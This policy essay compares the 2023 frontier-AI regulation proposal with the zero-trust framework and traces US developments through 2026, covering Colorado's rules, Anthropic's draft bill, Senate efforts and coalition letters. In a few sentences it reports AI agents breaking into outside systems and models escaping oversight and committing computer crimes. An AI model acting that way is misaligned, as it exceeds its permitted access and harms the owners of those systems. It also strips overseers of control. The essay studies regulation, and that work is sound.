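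The rules that fill in the law's details were still unfinished in late October 2026. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had published a draft on October 6 and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise would not bind anyone, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. The Chamber also wanted to narrow a rule on when officials may presume that software had materially influenced a decision, because such presumptions shift part of the burden of proof back to the company. EPIC, which had helped to write the zero-trust framework, joined two other groups in asking for stronger rules. In *A view from DC* on November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to take effect on time.

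### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill that would require the government to prove danger, rather than companies to prove safety. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model's release or use if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

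Independent evaluators registered with the department would examine developers and their models from time to time. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, so a danger discovered in the first week of a ten-week assessment might go unreported for more than two months.

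There is a respectable argument for making the government go to court. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but the department published no standard of proof. A judge would at least require evidence and let the company answer it. But the draft might not prevent a repeat, since the government could still have other legal powers to use against a model.

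The imminence requirement is harder to defend. Suppose evaluators conclude that a model could probably guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, but know of nobody planning to make one. Under the frontier paper's protocol, the developer would withhold the model unless its safeguards were reliable. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could argue that the danger was serious but not imminent, and the model would stay on sale unless the government persuaded the judge otherwise. By the time officials could identify an attacker, they might have only days to act.

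Under the draft, the chatbot that passed 3,000 tests would be safe from a court order, because its clean record leaves the government with no evidence to show a judge. The bill's reported wording would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. After safety advocates criticised the draft, Anthropic said that this wording was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it, according to The Next Web. None of these provisions would help the woman in Denver. Discrimination is not one of the three dangers the draft covers, so officials could not use its procedure to stop a hiring program even if they could prove that it had unlawfully rejected a million people.

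## Where the two sides agreed and where they diverged

Anthropic's draft dealt only with catastrophe, but in 2023 the frontier researchers and their critics had both considered other harms as well. Anderljung and colleagues wanted other laws to address present harms urgently. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC cited AI executives' own warnings of extinction to argue for strict rules. The three groups wrote, "Given the monumental stakes, blind trust in their benevolence is not an option."

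The zero-trust framework is a short programme for the whole field, while the frontier paper describes one regime in detail. Where the frontier column in this table has little in it, the paper usually leaves the matter to other laws.

| Provision | Anderljung and colleagues | Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous | Large AI models and automated decision systems, including hiring software |
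| Harms counted | Severe risks to public safety, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass disinformation and loss of human control | Discrimination, scams, election manipulation, lost privacy, lost jobs, environmental costs and corporate concentration |
| What triggers a duty | What a model might be able to do, perhaps estimated from its training computation | Mostly what a system is for, with some uses banned outright |
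| Timing | Before and during training, at release, then about every three months | Existing law at once, then new duties during development, before release and every year after it |
| Who writes the rules | Developers, academics, ethics and safety experts and consumer representatives, with governments making the results law | Legislators and regulators, without handing key parts to industry |
| Who tests | The developer, with outside experts | The company before release, and independent auditors afterwards |
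| Remedies | Public naming, fines, exclusion from the market, loss of a licence, withdrawal of the model | Enforcement of existing law, deletion of algorithms, bans, refusal of approval |
| Competition | Action against abuses of dominance, and help for small firms with the cost of compliance | Separation of cloud providers from commercial AI, and limits on how gatekeepers treat rivals and use their data |
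| Personal data | No limits proposed | Strict limits on sensitive data, most secondary uses and surveillance advertising |

### What both proposals required

Neither side trusted companies to regulate themselves. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably be insufficient for both frontier models and the best foundation models of 2023. But they called it "an important first step", since voluntary schemes can produce the tests and trained staff that a later law will need. The three groups thought voluntary promises helped companies delay such a law.

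This difference still mattered in September 2026, after several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. On September 29, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump promising internal controls, oversight teams and independent auditors, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A legislature could later make those audits compulsory, as the frontier researchers would have hoped. But Republican senators had blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, and companies could now cite the accord as a reason to wait. So far the critics' expectation looks more accurate, although nothing shows that the accord itself delayed legislation.

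Both proposals also called for an assessment before release. Anderljung and colleagues presented theirs as part of a "long tradition in AI ethics" of disclosing a model's risks, so they were borrowing from the field many of their critics came from. In their assessment, a frontier developer would check whether its model could design a weapon or deceive its evaluators, whereas the framework would have a company show that its system was lawful and worked as advertised.

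The frontier paper was more explicit than the framework about outside scrutiny before release. Anderljung and colleagues wanted experienced outsiders to examine a model before it was released and to publish their findings or send them to a regulator. They warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. The framework's independent audits would come after release, although regulators could demand more testing or inspection before approving a system. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cited, 98% agreed that leading AI developers should commission third-party audits of their models.

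Both sides wanted companies to remain under supervision after a product went on sale and to report serious problems. The frontier researchers wanted lighter, more frequent checks, while the three groups wanted a fuller assessment each year and an easy way for users to complain.

One statute for large models could have included all of this, and each side would have recognised much of its own proposal in it. They would have disagreed about what the testers should look for.

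### Capability or use

Suppose an airline runs its customer-service chatbot on a large language model, and an update makes the model much better at breaking into computer systems. Passengers still use the chatbot only to ask about lost luggage. Under the frontier paper, the developer should reassess the model before releasing the update, because another of the developer's customers may want to use the new ability.

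The frontier standards and the framework each cover a case that the other misses. If a government starts using the same model to judge whether asylum seekers are telling the truth, the frontier standards give nobody a new duty, because the model's capabilities haven't changed. The framework would require evidence that the system worked for this purpose, and would ban it altogether if it inferred emotions from applicants' faces.

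Neither side relied only on its own trigger. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that "simply understanding capabilities is not enough", because risk depends on how a model interacts with institutions and incentives. They also wanted to compare what people could do with a model to what they could already do without it. A chatbot that repeats easily found weapon-making instructions is less dangerous than its answers suggest. The three groups' proposals would have covered large language models before anyone had chosen a particular use for them.

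Both sides also worried about AI-generated deception in politics, but they would have dealt with it at different stages. The frontier researchers would have tested whether a model could mass-produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, and restricted its release if necessary. The framework would have punished people who wilfully used AI to stop others from voting. A government could do both. Release restrictions would reach foreign propagandists whom no court can fine, provided that they depended on a model whose developer controlled access, and penalties would still apply when the model was too weak to count as frontier AI.

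This is why I would not treat capability and use as rival theories of regulation.

One law can include both triggers, but it is harder to decide which harms a regulator with limited staff should look for first.

### Who writes the rules, and under which law

Anderljung and colleagues expected standards to develop from companies' own practice. AI developers would try out safety measures with academics and civil society, and the best measures would become national and international standards before any became law. The three groups opposed any regime that "outsources key aspects of the process to industry".

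The order matters because whoever writes the first draft largely decides what everyone else comments on. If developers spend two years building tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, those tests will be ready when a legislature wants a standard, while a test of how the same model treats job applicants of different backgrounds may not exist. Consumer representatives can improve the draft they are given, but they can't easily add a test that takes two years to build.

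The frontier researchers had partial answers. They wanted governments to pioneer testing methods for hiring, health care, finance and defence. To limit regulatory capture, they suggested involving many interest groups in rulemaking, relying on independent experts, rotating officials between roles and making former regulators wait before working for companies they had regulated. The three groups never explained where a regulator would get its tests if not from the companies.

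The AI Now Institute's distrust had some basis in experience. After the Senate held nine "insight forums" on AI, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West wrote in a statement from the institute that the forums were "a stalling tactic" that had moved the debate into a closed process dominated by industry.

The sides also disagreed about how much existing law could do. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate development only where a model could cause harm so serious that later remedies would be inadequate. That premise requires new powers. The three groups started with statutes already in force, an approach that suits harms that can be remedied later, as when a rejected job applicant receives back pay.

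Much of this disagreement is about what to do first. The framework also asked Congress for new privacy and competition laws, and the frontier researchers wanted guidance on how existing rules applied to frontier models. Neither approach has gone well in Washington. Federal agencies stopped enforcing much of the discrimination law that the critics relied on, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election.

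### Three proposals that combined the two

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the first attempt to cover both kinds of harm. They led the Senate subcommittee where Sam Altman had testified in May 2023, and they announced a framework for legislation on September 8, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

In a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A licence would depend on risk management, testing before release, control of data and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The summary uses both "register" and "licensing regime", which leaves some doubt about how often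 the body could refuse a licence.

The senators also took a good deal from the critics' agenda. Under their proposal, people could sue when an AI system breached their privacy or violated their civil rights, and they would have a right to human review of adverse decisions. Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. It would also prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-driven election interference.

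Yet the plan departed from both 2023 proposals where it combined them. The frontier researchers had said that licensing the systems of the time, which included GPT-4, might be excessive. The three groups wanted to ban facial recognition in public, but a licence would officially approve it. The senators also left out the separation of cloud providers from AI developers.

WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed Hawley and Blumenthal's plan but doubted that one body could know enough about fields as different as housing, health care and self-driving cars. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, supported the plan. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the plan "a strong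 and positive step". Smith's endorsement would not have reassured people who already suspected that licensing suited the largest companies.

The framework did not become law. In the next Congress, the senators proposed a narrower bill that would let people sue AI companies over the use of their creative works and personal data, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

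Before the Bletchley summit, the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute backed a licensing scheme like the senators' in an open letter to congressional leaders, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Encode Justice was a youth movement with nearly 900 members, and the Future of Life Institute had organised the March 2023 call for a pause in developing more powerful AI. They rejected the "false choice" between addressing documented harms and guarding against possible catastrophes.

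Their scheme would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrow AI, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would look for bias and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not sell an advanced system unless they showed that it was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

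The letter therefore combined the frontier paper's attention to capability with the zero-trust framework's burden of proof. It also restored the weighing of benefits that the framework had left out, which makes the burden more realistic. But "ethical" is even harder to prove than "not harmful". The groups also wanted a regulator like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was an odd choice because that agency lets carmakers certify their own compliance and does not approve new models before sale.

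The Ada Lovelace Institute and eleven others at the summit signed the third document, a November 1 statement. It called for legal liability and stronger powers for regulators, as well as enforcement of existing law and independent testing. Its signatories argued that AI safety was more than a laboratory science, because examiners should study systems where people use them and ask whether AI is the right tool at all. They also insisted that companies should not "assign and mark their own homework".

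AI Now and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the employer of the frontier paper's co-author Jess Whittlestone, both signed. This is the closest link between the two 2023 proposals, though Whittlestone did not sign personally. EPIC and Accountable Tech did not sign. The signatories noted that only a few civil-society groups had received invitations.

### Agreement on instruments

All three documents show that people worried about discrimination or catastrophe could support the same policy tools. It is less clear that they had the same priorities. Suppose an oversight body has enough staff for 50 examinations a year. It could examine the ten most capable models five times each, or examine 50 hiring, lending and policing programs once each. Both plans use independent testing but protect different people.

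Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models, while the signatories at Bletchley put enforcement against existing harms first, calling it "critical groundwork" for dealing with later risks. That argument has some merit, since an agency that has learned to inspect hiring software will already have investigators and legal powers when a more dangerous system appears. But inspecting hiring software would teach it little about how to tell whether a model can help make a virus.

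In 2023 the two sides agreed mainly on policy instruments. Each accepted that the harms that concerned the other were real enough to mention in a joint document, which went further than the letter to Sunak, but nobody had settled how to divide effort between the two sets of harms.

### The coalition letter of September 2026

Three years later, a broader coalition wrote to the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter on September 16, signed by 20 organisations and five individuals. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the democracy groups Common Cause and Issue One signed alongside AI safety organisations such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute. Encode Justice signed under its new name, Encode AI. One of the individual signatories, Girish Sastry, had given feedback on the frontier paper in 2023.

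They made three demands of any federal law:

- The government, not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models and their development, and companies should not be able to opt out.
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed.

The signatories' reason was that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". These risks were very different from the dangers on Public Citizen's 2023 list, such as fraud. The events of the summer probably made the new language easier to accept. The letter cited incidents in which AI models had escaped oversight and committed computer crimes, so loss of control was becoming a present harm, though one far smaller than the catastrophe the signatories feared.

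The letter leaves out most of what made the zero-trust framework distinctive. It does not mention discrimination, dismissal by software, personal data or market power, and the signatories did not ask for bans or a right to sue. They also did not ask for licences or specify what should happen to a model that fails its evaluation. They described their demands as a minimum and said that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention. Although the letter was short and concerned one bill, its contents still show what this coalition could agree on.

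In this case the signatories shared instruments and an aim, which was the frontier researchers' original one. The signatories also adopted the critics' refusal to let companies write the standards, saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

### Where the framework's authors stood in 2026

Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC did not sign the September letter, but they may have had other priorities or not been asked. Their other actions in 2026 are better evidence of whether they disagreed with it.

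In June AI Now signed a letter against the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. More than 130 groups signed, including the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West and Data & Society, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). Eight of the organisations on the September letter also signed, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. EPIC and Accountable Tech were not on the list of signatories.

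Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) covers both kinds of harm. Its signatories complained of biased hiring and medical care, chatbots that had pushed minors towards suicide, and AI systems that were making biological and chemical weapons easier to build. They objected that the draft "would not require a single company to actually make its product safe".

The signatories also challenged the distinction between capability and use. Supporters of the draft said that states could still regulate how companies deployed AI, but not how they developed it. The signatories replied that a company can stop a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon only by training it differently, so a rule about the model's behaviour is in effect a rule about its development. They made the same argument about stopping an algorithm from denying loans because of race.

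The argument is strong for weapons, where filters added after training are a weak defence, and it resembles the frontier researchers' case for intervening before release. It is weaker for loans, because a state can order a bank to stop using a discriminatory program without telling the developer how to build a better one. Even so, AI Now had endorsed the claim that governments must be able to intervene in development, which is very different from treating frontier rules as a distraction.

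The AI Now Institute's own work remained mostly about economic power and labour. Myers West testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June about the AI industry's risks to the economy and the public, according to the institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). A colleague testified about worker protections to a House subcommittee the same month. In December 2025 the institute had launched a report on using policy to stop data centre expansion. It had also published a report in April 2025 on national-security risks from weakened AI safety frameworks, according to its list of announcements.

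EPIC spent the year defending state laws. Its president, Alan Butler, argued that President Trump could not cancel them by executive order, and EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to override them either. EPIC called the White House's March proposals for a national AI law "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also regretted that Colorado's replacement law had dropped safety and testing requirements. These positions were consistent with the 2023 framework, except that EPIC now looked to the states for the protection it had once sought from federal officials.

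States can pursue both agendas without settling which matters more. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law to certify independent AI evaluators and another to register AI auditors. Lau and colleagues reported that he signed a new No Robo Bosses Act on September 30, after vetoing an earlier version the year before. Its limit on firing by AI alone closely resembles one of the framework's five bans and has the same weakness, since a hurried human review could satisfy either rule.

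In Congress, a later bill from Obernolte and Trahan, the FRONTIER Act, would make the distinction that the June letter attacked, between AI developers and the businesses that use AI. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar new state requirements for developers on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI. The bill might block a state law requiring independent bias audits of hiring software if a court treated the software's vendor as a developer, and allow the law if the duty fell on employers.

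On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, as both coalitions had asked. Someone would still have to decide what "more protective" means. If a state required every hiring program to pass an annual bias test but had weaker rules than federal law on dangerous capabilities, the two sides of 2023 could reasonably disagree about which law protected people better.
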